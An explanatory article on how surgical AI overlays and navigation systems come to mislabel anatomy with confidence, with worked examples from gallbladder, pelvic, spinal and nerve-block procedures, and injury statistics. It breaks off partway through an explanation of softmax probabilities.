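# When surgical AI confidently mislabels anatomy: how the errors arise and how to avoid acting on them

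## What the AI shows during an operation and why a wrong label can injure

Some AI systems analyse the video of an operation as it happens and mark anatomy on the screen, showing a duct in one colour, a nerve in another, and sometimes a whole area as safe to cut. Suppose that during a gallbladder removal such a system colours the common bile duct and labels it "cystic duct". The surgeon has been looking for the cystic duct, which has to be clipped and cut, so the label matches what the surgeon expected to find. The surgeon is now about to clip and cut the common bile duct, the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the bowel.

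The coloured shape on the screen is an overlay, meaning anything the system draws on top of the live picture. Many overlays come from segmentation, in which the model assigns every pixel to a class such as liver, duct or background, and the program paints each class in its own colour. For each pixel, the model gives every class a probability, and the highest is the model's confidence. If a patch of tissue gets 0.97 for cystic duct and 0.02 for common bile duct, the program paints it as cystic duct. Unless the designers have added some cue, it paints the same colour at 0.55, so the surgeon can't tell a near-certain answer from a marginal one. Even 0.97 is only the model's own estimate, which may be badly off.

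### Gallbladder anatomy and the critical view of safety

The liver makes bile, which drains through the right and left hepatic ducts. These join to form the common hepatic duct, which runs down towards the bowel. The gallbladder, a pouch under the liver that stores bile, connects to this main channel through a side branch called the cystic duct. Below the point where the cystic duct joins it, the main channel is called the common bile duct. It passes behind the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel, and empties into it. A patient can do without the gallbladder and the cystic duct, but not the main channel, which carries nearly all of the liver's bile.

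Surgeons usually remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), working through small incisions with long instruments and a camera. They have to cut through two attachments, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Both lie in or beside the hepatocystic triangle, whose sides are the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver. Fat and fibrous tissue fill the triangle, so at the start of the operation the surgeon sees a covered surface with a few bulges.

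The standard safeguard is the critical view of safety. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, guidance from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, gives its three conditions:

1. The surgeon has cleared the hepatocystic triangle of fat and fibrous tissue. The common bile duct and common hepatic duct do not have to be exposed.
2. The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface it was attached to, the cystic plate, is visible.
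3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The method comes from open surgery. Strasberg (2010) explains that surgeons first identified and looped the likely cystic duct and artery, then detached the gallbladder completely from the liver to show that nothing else was connected to it. In keyhole surgery, they detach only enough of the gallbladder to show the same thing. If the surgeon has isolated the common bile duct by mistake, clearing the tissue behind the neck of the gallbladder should reveal an extra tube, the common hepatic duct, which continues upwards from the common bile duct.

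*2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (de’Angelis, Catena and colleagues, 2021) reports that a complete critical view is easy to obtain in only about half of operations, and that advanced inflammation or scarring can make it impossible. SAGES treats failure to obtain this view as useful, because it alerts the surgeon to danger before any cut. When the AI labels a duct early in the dissection, the surgeon gets a name for it before doing the work that could give this warning.

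### What an injury does, and how often it happens

Bile that escapes from a cut duct can inflame the lining of the abdomen and lead to sepsis. The duct may later narrow and become infected repeatedly. Clinicians usually separate minor from major injuries. De'Angelis and colleagues describe a minor injury as a burn or partial cut with no loss of tissue, which a surgeon can typically stitch. In a major injury, such as when someone clips and cuts through the common bile duct, part of the duct is lost, and surgeons repair it by joining what remains to a loop of small bowel. They put mortality after duct injury at up to 3.5%.

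Patients can still have complications after a bile duct injury is repaired. *Bile duct injury after cholecystectomy* followed 111 patients for a median of almost nine years after specialist reconstruction. Twenty-one developed infection of the bile ducts, and 17 had a narrowing at the join. Peregrin (2025), in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, an article for the American College of Surgeons, gives a long-term mortality as high as 20.8%, 8.8% above that expected for the patients' ages.

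The injury rate depends heavily on which injuries are counted. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injury at about 0.15 to 0.36% of keyhole operations in recent large series, and at 0.4 to 1.5% when lesser injuries and bile leaks are included. The guideline by de'Angelis and colleagues gives major injury rates of 0.1% in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies, and rates for injuries of every kind of 0.4% and 0.8%. It also cites an English national study that counted only patients who needed the duct reconstructed and found a rate of about 0.1%, and a Swedish registry that included leaks and found 1.3% for keyhole operations.

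These percentages are small, but the operation is very common. Peregrin puts the number of keyhole gallbladder removals in the United States at 750,000 to a million a year. At rates of 0.15 to 0.36%, that would mean about 1,100 to 3,600 major injuries annually.

Better equipment has not obviously reduced bile duct injuries. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, found these injuries in 0.72% of robot-assisted operations and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. One surgeon Peregrin interviewed suspects the rate is higher because surgeons use the robot for the hardest gallbladders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was also about three times as high among low-risk patients (0.47% against 0.15%). Some of the difference may come from surgeons still learning to use the robot.

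### Surgeons misread the same anatomy

Surgeons also make the mistake in the opening case when no software is involved. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) examined 252 major injuries in patients whom other doctors had referred to them. Using operative notes, X-rays and, for 22 operations, unedited video, they judged whether each injury came from a failure of the surgeon's perception, knowledge and decisions, or technical skill. They traced 97% of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to faults in technical skill.

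In 61% of the cases, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it deliberately. The videos show that adhesions held the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct, covering the real cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common bile duct stood out and seemed to run straight into it, as a cystic duct does. Dissection made the mistake more convincing, because once the duct was free of the surrounding tissue, it moved with the gallbladder. In six videos, the surgeon pulled towards the patient's head instead of sideways, which brought the two ducts into line.

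Once surgeons had formed the belief, they kept it despite a good deal of contrary evidence, such as clips that did not reach all the way across the duct. When they came upon another duct, they usually took it for an accessory one. In 75% of the operations, they finished without suspecting an injury. They also often misread X-rays of the ducts, which they take after injecting dye. Of the 43 routine X-rays that showed the injury, they read nine correctly. When they ordered the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of those injuries may have been more obvious, but the contrast suggests that people often misread a test when they are already sure of the answer.

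Way and colleagues' 97% figure uses a broad definition of misperception, which includes both deliberately cutting a misidentified duct and damaging a duct the surgeon never saw while working at what seemed a safe distance. They reviewed only operations in which they knew an injury had occurred, so the figure describes how injuries arise, not how often surgeons misread anatomy. The pattern is familiar to specialists. L. Michael Brunt, who chaired SAGES's task force on safe gallbladder removal, told Peregrin that videos of these injuries look very similar from one case to the next.

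A labelling system should therefore be compared with a surgeon who is sometimes both wrong and certain. A system that makes mistakes could still reduce injuries if its mistakes occurred in different cases from the surgeon's. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because most current systems, as Cosma and colleagues point out, work only from the two-dimensional video, the same picture that misled the surgeons. When the real cystic duct is covered, the model cannot label it, but the video clearly shows a tube that appears to enter the gallbladder. Only testing can show how the model labels that tube. If the label is wrong, the surgeon may take it as independent agreement, although it is based on the same misleading image.

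### What each kind of output establishes

**Named structures.** Some systems box, outline or colour a structure and name it. The name may be wrong, and unmarked tissue may still contain a duct, although a surgeon may trust the name and, perhaps without noticing, assume that unmarked tissue is clear. In their review, Cosma and colleagues give an early Japanese landmark detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds and locates its targets. The detector scored only 0.074 on the cystic duct, the smallest and most important duct, and 0.320 on the common bile duct. Two expert surgeons still judged the displayed landmarks valid in 22 of 23 test videos, so expert approval of a display doesn't show that the model detects the ducts well. The model can also mark only what the camera sees. A duct under scar, behind the gallbladder or outside the frame gets no mark, and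 unmarked tissue looks the same on screen whether or not a duct lies beneath it.

Some systems mark a Go zone, where dissection is expected to be safe, and a No-Go zone, where it is expected to be dangerous. A green area shows the model's imitation of where expert surgeons said they would dissect, though it can look like permission to cut. A surgeon can't check that area against the tissue as they could check a named duct. When researchers tested GoNoGoNet on new cases, it labeled 92% of pixels correctly but found only 52% of the Go zone. Background pixels probably explain the difference, since each frame contains many of them and they are easy to label correctly.

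Researchers have also run the same model on videos of real injuries. In 11 operations with a duct injury, surgeons made more instrument contacts outside the Go zone than in 11 operations without one, which is encouraging. But the contacts that caused the injuries were spread across No-Go, Go and unclassified areas, so some of the damage happened in tissue that the model would have marked as safe.

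Some systems judge the critical view of safety, estimating whether each of its three conditions holds or whether the view as a whole is complete. A surgeon may take "complete" as a signal to clip and cut, but the program has assessed only how the exposed area looks, and another structure could lie behind it. The reference standard is also uncertain, because surgeons disagree about whether the hepatocystic triangle is fully clear.

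Accuracy figures for these systems can be misleadingly high. SurgSmart, a Chinese video-assessment system, scored between 79 and 98% on the individual conditions, but the complete view was present in only 4.33% of the 431 videos its developers tried it on. A program that always answered "incomplete" would have been right on the overall question more than 95% of the time. A live test of a different model, in 40 planned operations, had a more even mix of complete and incomplete views. The model agreed with the surgeon on 33 of 34 complete views and on all six incomplete ones, but a perfect score on six cases is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. The test also measured only agreement with the surgeon's own report, and Way and colleagues had found surgeons' certainty unreliable.

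**Positions on a scan.** Navigation systems show the tip of an instrument as a point on a scan made before surgery. They depend on registration, the alignment of that scan with the patient's body. The surgeon may use the display to read a distance, such as four millimetres to an artery. Errors in the alignment make this distance inaccurate, and it doesn't account for tissue that has shifted or that the surgeon has removed since the scan. The injury reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, concern this kind of display.

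Newer models that combine images and language can describe the scene in a sentence, for instance that the cystic duct and artery are both clearly visible. Cosma and colleagues warn that a fluent description can be anatomically wrong, and readers tend to assume that whoever writes such a sentence has looked at the tissue and understood it. An error in text can also be harder to spot than one in an overlay, because an outline sits on particular tissue, where the surgeon can see that it is misplaced, while a sentence may not make clear which tube it describes.

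No output of any of these kinds can show that a hidden duct is absent, or that a structure is safe to divide.

### Systems in use in 2026

The best-known overlay product is Eureka, from the Tokyo company Anaut. The Japanese health ministry approved its Eureka α software on 12 April 2024. Anaut (2024) described it as a device that supports surgeons' visual recognition in real time by highlighting the connective tissue that marks planes for dissection, which is a narrower purpose than naming every structure in view. According to NS Medical Devices, the processed picture appears on a second monitor, so the main surgical display has no coloured overlay.

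In June 2026, surgeons at St Mark's, the National Bowel Hospital in London, used Eureka during a bowel resection on a woman in her sixties. It was the system's first use in the United Kingdom and its first in surgery outside Japan. Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) reports that the system can show connective tissue in turquoise and nerves in green, either constantly or in pulses. Kapil Sahnan, a consultant surgeon at the hospital, told reporters that it points out "hidden structures which perhaps you can't see". Software that reads a camera image may well pick out a faint nerve that a surgeon has overlooked, but it cannot detect a nerve hidden under other tissue. Sahnan also said that work was under way to establish whether the system brings a genuine benefit.

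The Japanese companies Lpixel and Olympus have approval in Japan for EIRL Surgery LC, which is used in gallbladder removal. Its stated function is to display anatomical landmarks and so lower the risk of duct injury, according to Washinmura's *Approval Granted for 'EIRL Surgery LC', an AI System Supporting Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026). The product grew out of joint research at Oita University and Fukuoka Institute of Technology, as the universities announced in Washinmura's *AI-Powered Endoscopic Surgical Support System 'EIRL Surgery LC' Receives Regulatory Approval* (2026). The Oita group's published live trials covered 10 and 20 operations, which is enough to show that the overlay runs in an operating room but too few to show an effect on injuries, since major ones occur in only a few operations per thousand.

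Other systems influence the surgeon's actions less directly. Three hospitals have used SurgSmart to score the quality of the critical view, and 15 of the 18 participating surgeons improved. SurgFlow has run in shadow mode in three operations, making live predictions without displaying them to the operating surgeon. Outside abdominal surgery, a team in London has used AI guidance in a pituitary operation.

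Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and found 39 reports that developed or evaluated a model for gallbladder anatomy or safety. Twenty-four went no further than offline or internal testing, six reached an operating room, and one, on SurgSmart, followed a system after deployment. None of the 39 showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

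## The kinds of labelling error and how each one shows

An accuracy score usually counts every wrong pixel equally, so labelling a strip of liver as gallbladder lowers a model's score as much as labelling the same number of pixels of common bile duct as cystic duct. The liver error would probably change nothing, but the duct error might lead the surgeon to cut the common bile duct. For people using the display, it is more useful to sort errors by what appears on the screen and what a surgeon might do because of it.

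| Error | What appears on the screen | What the surgeon may do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless name on a critical structure | The common bile duct, neatly outlined, with the label "cystic duct" | Clip and cut it |
| Safe zone over critical tissue | A green area that extends across a duct | Dissect there |
| Missed structure | Ordinary tissue with no colour on it | Treat the area as clear |
| Correct label in the wrong place | The right name, a few millimetres from the structure | Cut or drill beside the outline, into the structure |
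| Wrong level, side or layer | A well-drawn vertebra with the wrong number | Operate on a healthy part |
| False description | A fluent sentence about a view that isn't there | Accept a step as finished |

Labelling a critical structure as a harmless one and drawing a safe zone too large are both false safe labels, because the display presents critical tissue as safe to handle. The other errors can do as much damage, but only if the surgeon also makes an assumption, such as that an unlabelled area contains no critical tissue.

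### A harmless name on a critical structure

The cystic duct and the common bile duct are both tubes, and in some patients they are nearly the same width. The cystic duct is defined by what its two ends connect to. Early in the dissection, fat covers at least one of those ends, so the image may not contain enough information to identify the duct. A segmentation model still has to assign every pixel a class. If the visible stretch resembles the cystic ducts in its training images, the model labels it as cystic duct, sometimes with a high probability that depends more on the training than on the tissue in view.

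The outline can be excellent even when the label is wrong. Finding the edge of a tube against yellow fat is much easier than working out which tube it is, and a crisp border shows only that the model found the edge. A surgeon therefore can't verify the label by checking how well the outline fits the duct.

Surgeons' own mistakes suggest which labels are likely to be wrong. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*, a paper on unusual ducts from the right side of the liver, reports that surgeons most often mistake the common bile duct or an aberrant right hepatic duct for the cystic duct. In some people, an aberrant duct drains part of the right liver separately, and the cystic duct may open into it instead of into the main bile duct. The surgeon then mistakes the part of the aberrant duct beyond the opening for more cystic duct, and ties it, cuts it or damages it while dissecting. *Injuries during Laparoscopic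 Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims, describes the same confusions and adds another involving the right hepatic artery. This artery supplies the right side of the liver and sometimes loops close to the gallbladder, where it can be mistaken for the cystic artery.

A model with no class for an aberrant duct can't label one correctly. At best it leaves the duct unmarked, and otherwise it labels the duct as a structure it does have a class for. More training on ordinary anatomy won't fix this, because it doesn't add the missing class.

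Labelling errors are sometimes visible on the screen. The label may switch between "cystic duct" and "common bile duct" as the assistant moves the camera, or the system may label two separate tubes "cystic duct". The label may also contradict the anatomy. For example, a "cystic duct" that continues behind the duodenum is probably the common bile duct. But a steady, plausible label can stay on the wrong tube for the whole dissection, so the absence of these signs is only weak reassurance.

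In ultrasound-guided nerve blocks, the same error can cause a different injury. The anaesthetist steers a needle towards a nerve on a grey, grainy image and injects local anaesthetic around it. In *Current Status and Future Projections of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ultrasonography*, Tire, Mermer and colleagues (2026) describe systems such as ScanNav Anatomy PNB and NerveSIGHT, which typically colour nerves yellow, arteries red and veins blue. They warn that a system may label a vessel as a nerve, but give no rate for this error. Whereas a gallbladder surgeon may cut a mislabelled structure, an anaesthetist may steer the needle towards it and inject into the vessel. This can send enough anaesthetic to the brain and heart to cause seizures or stop the heart.

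An anaesthetist can tell a vein from an artery by pressing with the probe, which usually flattens a vein, by looking for an artery's pulse, or by using Doppler ultrasound, which shows moving blood as colour. Tire and colleagues count it as an advantage that the overlay gives a "Doppler-like" awareness of vessels without switching Doppler on, but for this error it looks more like a disadvantage. The overlay classifies vessels by their appearance in the grey image, so an anaesthetist who leaves Doppler off loses the measurement of blood movement that could show that the overlay's colour is wrong.

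According to the review, systems trained on diverse data should recognise variants such as a median nerve that divides in two, but tumours, scarring and rare congenital anomalies can make the systems fail unpredictably. Both may be true, depending on whether the training images included the variant, which the anaesthetist can't tell from the screen.

In pelvic surgery, a nerve may be mislabelled as harmless connective tissue. The nerves that control the bladder and sexual function run as thin, pale strands through the tissue that the surgeon divides to free the rectum. If Eureka coloured one of them turquoise (connective tissue) instead of green (nerve), it would look like part of the plane for dissection, and its appearance might give the surgeon little reason to doubt the colour.

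### A safe zone that reaches critical tissue

The outline of a duct should stop at the duct's wall, so an error often looks wrong. A Go zone has no anatomical edge to check against. The program paints a pixel green when the model's probability for "safe to dissect" is at or above a threshold that the designers chose, so the zone's border can run straight across fat with a duct underneath. Raising the threshold can shrink the green area but never enlarge it.

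For the comparison mentioned earlier, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 keyhole gallbladder removals with a bile duct injury and 11 without. The operations without an injury involved inflamed gallbladders, and experts considered them safely done. The researchers recorded whether each contact between an instrument and tissue, including the one that caused each injury, fell in the model's Go zone, its No-Go zone or neither.

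Surgeons in the injury group worked outside the Go zone more often. The difference in the proportion of contacts outside it was 33.6% overall (99% confidence interval 31.0 to 36.2). It was 23.5% (20.0 to 27.0) for sharp dissection, or cutting, and 32.1% (27.2 to 37.0) for blunt dissection, in which the surgeon pushes or spreads tissue apart. These intervals are surprisingly narrow for 22 operations. They were probably calculated as if each contact were independent, although contacts within one operation share the same surgeon and anatomy. If so, the uncertainty about the next operation is larger than the intervals suggest.

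The contacts that caused the injuries are more informative about labelling errors. Four of the 11 (36%) fell in the No-Go zone, two (18%) in the Go zone and five (45%) outside both. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 11 to 69% for the No-Go share and about 2 to 52% for the Go share.

The two contacts in the Go zone are false safe labels. A surgeon watching the display would have seen green where the injury happened, and following the display would have meant carrying on. At the five contacts outside both zones, the display would have shown neither green nor red, so the outcome would have depended on how the surgeon interpreted the lack of a label. A surgeon trained to dissect only on green might have moved away, while one who relied on red as the warning might have gone ahead.

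The two errors also need different remedies. To remove false safe labels, designers have to make the model mark tissue green less readily. To add warnings where the model leaves dangerous tissue unmarked, they need a better No-Go model or a rule that surgeons treat unmarked tissue as dangerous. But surgeons often have to work in unmarked tissue, so they may soon stop following such a rule.

Khalid and colleagues obtained these counts after setting the Go threshold as high as they could, which leaves green only where the model's probability was highest. Suppose the tissue at a contact has a Go probability of 0.7. It is green at a threshold of 0.5 and blank at 0.9, although the probability is the same. Raising the threshold therefore turns some false safe labels into blanks. At a lower threshold, some of the five contacts in neither zone could have been green, and at least two contacts would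 have been in the Go zone. Those two are troubling because they stayed green even at the highest setting. Raising the threshold until no green is left would remove every false safe label, but it would also leave the surgeon with no Go zone to use.

The study can't show that the display would have prevented the four injuries from contact in the No-Go zone, because the surgeons operated without it. Some might have stopped when they saw the warning, but others might have ignored it, particularly if red had already appeared many times that day without consequence. The injury counts don't include a false-alarm rate. By the time of the damaging contact, the surgeon may also have spent twenty minutes dissecting in the belief that the common bile duct was the cystic duct. A warning that late might not have changed the surgeon's mind, since Way and colleagues found that surgeons tend to explain away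 contrary evidence.

The study also can't show that the two green spots would have caused an injury, since these surgeons injured the duct without seeing the software's output. The concern is that a surgeon will injure a patient because they trusted the green, which can't happen in an operation without the display. The contrast between the two groups is also sharper than it would be across ordinary cases, because experts had picked the comparison group as examples of safe surgery and the other operations were known to have ended in injury.

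A trial in which surgeons see the zones during the operation could measure how they use them. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a randomised trial that displays the output of GoNoGoNet and a second model on a monitor in the operating room. The planned 70 participants may be enough to detect a change in where surgeons dissect, but are far too few to detect a change in duct injuries.

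A surgeon can look for some signs of an oversized safe zone. Its border may jump when the pull on the gallbladder changes, although the tissue underneath is the same. The zone may also spread over fat that nobody has opened yet, or reach below Rouvière's sulcus, a groove on the underside of the liver that surgeons use as a rough lower limit for dissection.

### A critical structure with no mark on it

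A patch of tissue may be unmarked because the model gave every critical class a low probability. It may also contain a faint duct whose probability fell just short of the threshold, or a structure the designers never created a class for.

A system is unlikely to leave structures unmarked at random. Cosma and colleagues list conditions that make the area around the gallbladder look unfamiliar: inflammation, scarring, a shrunken gallbladder, a stone stuck in its neck, unusual anatomy, bleeding, smoke, too much traction and a poor camera angle. Several of these also make the operation harder. The system may therefore leave most structures unmarked in the operations where the surgeon would most like help, after performing well enough in easy ones for the surgeon to place some trust in it.

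The ureters, which carry urine from the kidneys to the bladder, show a form of this error that is less obvious in gallbladder surgery. A ureter is long, and the surgeon often sees only a short stretch of it through the thin membrane that lines the pelvis. In a hysterectomy it passes just beneath the uterine artery, which the surgeon has to seal and cut. An overlay may colour the visible stretch correctly but stop where fat covers the ureter. The surgeon may then think the area past the colour is safe and place the sealing device a centimetre further on. A surgeon who thinks about it can at least spot this error, because a ureter doesn't end in the middle of the pelvic wall. The surgeon should assume that it continues beyond the coloured stretch.

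A worse case combines two errors. The blood vessels to the ovary or testis run close to the ureter for part of its course and can look much like it in a still picture. If the model labels one of these vessels "ureter" and leaves the real ureter unmarked, the surgeon may stop looking for the ureter and assume the unmarked tissue beside the vessel is safe. Surgeons commonly tell the two apart by movement, since a ureter contracts in slow waves, especially after a gentle touch. A model that analyses each frame separately can't detect this movement, so it is worth checking for even when the outline looks convincing.

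Thyroid surgery can injure the recurrent laryngeal nerve, a thin strand that runs up beside the windpipe and moves the vocal cord. Injury on one side can leave the patient hoarse, and injury on both sides can obstruct breathing. The nerve is easy to confuse with a small artery or a fibrous band. It may also divide before it reaches the voice box, and if an overlay marks only one branch, the other can look like tissue the surgeon can cut. In a few people, the right nerve crosses the neck directly from the side instead of following its usual looping course. A model trained on the usual course may then mark a band of tissue there as the nerve, giving the surgeon a reason to stop searching for the real one.

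A missed structure is the hardest error to see because there is no mark on the screen to examine. The best clue is often a mark that disappeared a few seconds ago. If a coloured strand loses its colour while the tissue is still in view, the structure is still there and only the model's probability has changed.

### A correct label in the wrong place

The systems discussed so far label the picture that the surgeon is looking at. Navigation systems carry positions over from a scan made before the operation, so they can identify an artery correctly on the scan and still show it in the wrong place in the patient. Registration usually goes like this:

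1. The team picks out several points on the scan, such as the corners of the eyes or markers stuck to the skin.
2. They touch the same points on the patient with a pointer whose position the system tracks.
3. The software finds the rotation and shift that bring the two sets of points closest together, normally by minimising the sum of the squared distances between matching pairs.
4. It applies the same rotation and shift to every later position of the instrument, and draws the tip on the scan.

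The distances left over in the third step measure how well the points fit, and the system may display this measurement. The surgeon needs to know the error where the instrument is working, which can be quite different. If the skin under all the markers has slid three millimetres in the same direction, the points still match perfectly, but every position on the screen is three millimetres out.

A small rotation has a similar effect, and the error grows with distance from the centre of rotation. It is roughly that distance multiplied by the angle in radians. A two-degree rotation (0.035 radians) moves a point 20 millimetres from the centre by 0.7 millimetres and a point 100 millimetres away by 3.5 millimetres. If the markers are on the face and the surgeon is working deep in the sinuses, the fit at the markers may look fine while the display shows an artery four millimetres from the instrument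 that is really half a millimetre away.

The method also assumes that the patient's anatomy has kept the shape it had in the scanner. That is reasonable for the skull, but the brain sinks when the surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains away. The liver changes shape when the team inflates the abdomen with gas and lifts the liver aside. Registration can be accurate at the start of the operation and wrong an hour later, with no change on the screen.

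Tire and colleagues explain that the advancing needle in a nerve block compresses fat and pushes layers of tissue aside, and that clinicians, particularly inexperienced ones, may mistake the moving tissue for the needle tip. Ultrasound can also show the needle in the wrong place when echoes return from the weaker beams that spread out to the sides of the main one. In either case, the anaesthetist may inject somewhere else even though the AI has coloured the nerve correctly. Safety depends on the distance between the needle and the nerve, and an error in either position makes the apparent distance wrong.

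Overlays on live video can also lag behind the tissue, because the software needs time to process each frame and may draw the result on a later one. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and tissue moving across the view at 20 millimetres a second, the outline is four millimetres out. The surgeon can see the colour slide off the edge of the duct during movement and settle back when it stops. It is sensible to hold the camera still before relying on an outline.

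Misplacement on a scan is harder to notice. The system marks the instrument's position with a cross on a sharp image of the patient's anatomy, and the cross looks plausible wherever it lands. Surgeons usually check the alignment by touching a recognisable landmark, such as a bony ridge, with the instrument and seeing whether the cross lands on the same ridge in the image. This tests the alignment only near that landmark, so the landmark should be as close as possible to where the surgeon intends to cut.

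### The wrong level, side or layer

In spinal surgery, AI can also mislabel vertebrae by miscounting them. Most people have five lumbar vertebrae (L1 to L5) in the lower back, above the sacrum, the fused bone at the back of the pelvis. In some people the lowest one is fused to the sacrum, leaving four free. In others the top segment of the sacrum is separate and looks like a sixth lumbar vertebra.

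Suppose a model names the lowest free vertebra L5 and counts upwards. If the patient has a sixth free lumbar vertebra, the model labels S1, normally the top of the sacrum, as L5, the true L5 as L4, and so on up the spine. A surgeon who follows these labels to operate on the disc between L4 and L5 will open the space one level too low. If the patient's L5 is fused to the sacrum, the surgeon will open the space one level too high.

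This display may outline every vertebra perfectly and still number them wrongly. The numbers run in the right order, so they seem to support one another, but they all depend on the same starting point. Numbering from the top of the spine avoids that starting point but needs an image that extends far enough, and counting from the lowest rib can fail in someone with an extra or missing rib. People can also disagree about what to call an in-between vertebra. If the radiologist and the software count differently, each can be consistent and the surgeon can still end up at the wrong disc. The warning signs are four or six free vertebrae, an unusually narrow lowest disc, or a bony wing that joins the last vertebra to the pelvis. With any of these, the team should match the level to the original scan by its shape and position, not by its number alone.

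A model that receives only the image may correctly identify a ureter but label the left one as the right. This can happen when an ultrasound probe is held the wrong way round, which produces a mirror image, or when the camera is rotated, which changes which part of the picture corresponds to the patient's left. Moving a finger or an instrument on a known side of the patient shows at once whether the picture is the right way round.

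Labels can also be wrong about depth. Some surgeons start a keyhole operation by pushing an optical trocar, a clear-tipped tube with a camera inside, through the wall of the abdomen and watching the layers pass. Pushing too far can injure the bowel or a major vessel. In *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026) divided the round picture into 28 sectors, since several tissues are often in view together, and trained a model to assign each sector to one of nine tissues, from the fat under the skin to the bowel. They tested it on 71 recordings with 29,151 sectors that clinicians had labelled.

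The complete system named 64.6% of sectors correctly. On a stricter measure, which combines false labels with missed ones and gives all nine tissues equal weight, it scored 0.507 out of 1. It was still weak on bowel and on preperitoneal fat, the layer just outside the membrane that lines the abdomen. These tissues are near the point where the surgeon has to stop pushing, so if the display shows a shallower layer than the tip has reached, the surgeon may keep pushing.

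The study also shows that software can hide flicker, which is a warning sign of error. When the model judged each frame separately, the label in an average sector changed 66.2 times a minute. Athreya and colleagues then added steps that smooth the labels over time, make neighbouring sectors more likely to agree, and allow a label to move only one layer at a time, forwards or back, in the anatomical order. The changes fell by about 70%, to 19.5 a minute, but wrong labels fell only from 40.0% to 35.4% of sectors. The smoothed display would look far more dependable to someone watching, although more than a third of its labels would still be wrong.

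Smoothing improved the results, and constant flicker would make the labels hard to use. But a label that keeps changing lets the surgeon see that the model's output is uncertain, so designers who smooth out the changes should show that uncertainty another way. The study acknowledges that the anatomical constraint can also suppress a real change, or a thin layer that is visible only briefly. The smoothing also used frames from later in the recording, which a live system wouldn't have, so these results don't show how well one would perform during an operation.

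### A fluent but false description

A language model writes a description one piece at a time, choosing words that are likely given the image and the words so far. Many accounts of gallbladder surgery contain some version of "the cystic duct and artery were identified and clipped". That makes the sentence likely even before the image is taken into account, so a model can produce it when the image gives it little support. For example, the description "the surgeon is clipping the cystic duct" may have the instrument, the action and the location right when the surgeon is actually clipping the common bile duct.

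For this reason, a single score for how closely a description matches an expert's is not much use. *SurgPace* (2026), a paper on language models for surgery, sets out a better scheme for a blinded clinical audit. Its graders mark six things separately:

- the identity and number of the instruments
- the tissue that each instrument is working on
- the action
- the anatomical direction
- the positions of things relative to one another
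- any content that the reference description does not support

Each item gets a score from 0 to 4. On the last item, 4 means the model added nothing unsupported and 0 means severe or pervasive invention. A model that named the wrong duct as the one being clipped would lose marks for the tissue but might not lose any for instruments or action, so averaging the scores would hide the error.

The scheme is a limited measure of danger. Graders compare the model's description with a reference description and skip any of the first five items that the reference doesn't cover. If the reference leaves out the common bile duct, a false statement about it can lose marks only under the item for unsupported content. That item measures how much the model invented, not how much harm the invention could do. A false report of an extra grasper may be as long as a false report of a completed critical view, but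 only the false critical view would encourage someone to cut.

*Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* (Stueker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2025) compared two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on videos of 15 gallbladder and 15 appendix operations between June and September 2024. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The videos ran at one frame per second, which removes much of the movement that helps a surgeon identify tissue, including the pulse of an artery. A model can still describe the scene as though it had received the full video.

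*SurgOnAir* (2026) presents a system that narrates surgical video in real time and matches each description to the moment it refers to. This timing matters for safety because a statement such as "The duct is clear of surrounding tissue" may no longer be true by the time the surgeon reads it, if someone has moved the gallbladder since the model started the sentence.

Inventions don't necessarily make up a smaller share of a stronger model's errors. *AnesTRACE* (2026), a benchmark for anaesthesia during surgery, classifies the main errors that five models made when answering single questions about a case. For GPT-6-Astra, 18.3% of the errors came from citing evidence that the case did not support, and 7.0% from misreading an observation. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 5.7% and 15.6%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they do not show that GPT-6-Astra invents evidence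 more often, and the tasks concern anaesthesia rather than the naming of ducts. Still, the results suggest that someone checking a strong model should spend less time on whether it misread a value and more on whether the evidence it cites exists.

A false description is hard to spot because it reads as fluently as a true one. One sign is that it would fit almost any gallbladder operation. Another is that it stays the same after the camera has moved to a different view. The surgeon can also ask the system to outline the tube it means on the video, then check the outline against the tissue. If the system can't outline the tube, its description shouldn't count as evidence that anyone has identified the duct.

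## Why a model can be confident and wrong

A segmentation model can give a wrong label a probability of 98% without malfunctioning. It calculates this probability by comparing the classes its designers chose. Neither that calculation nor the usual training guarantees that labels with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time.

### From pixels to a probability

A small patch of video shows part of a tube. The camera records each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using weights fixed in training. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones respond to textures and larger shapes. For each pixel, the last layer produces one score per class. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit.

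The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for *n* classes are z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class *i* is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The software then gives the pixel the class with the highest probability. Kujur (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, uses the same two steps to outline blood cells. With three classes, the patch might come out like this:

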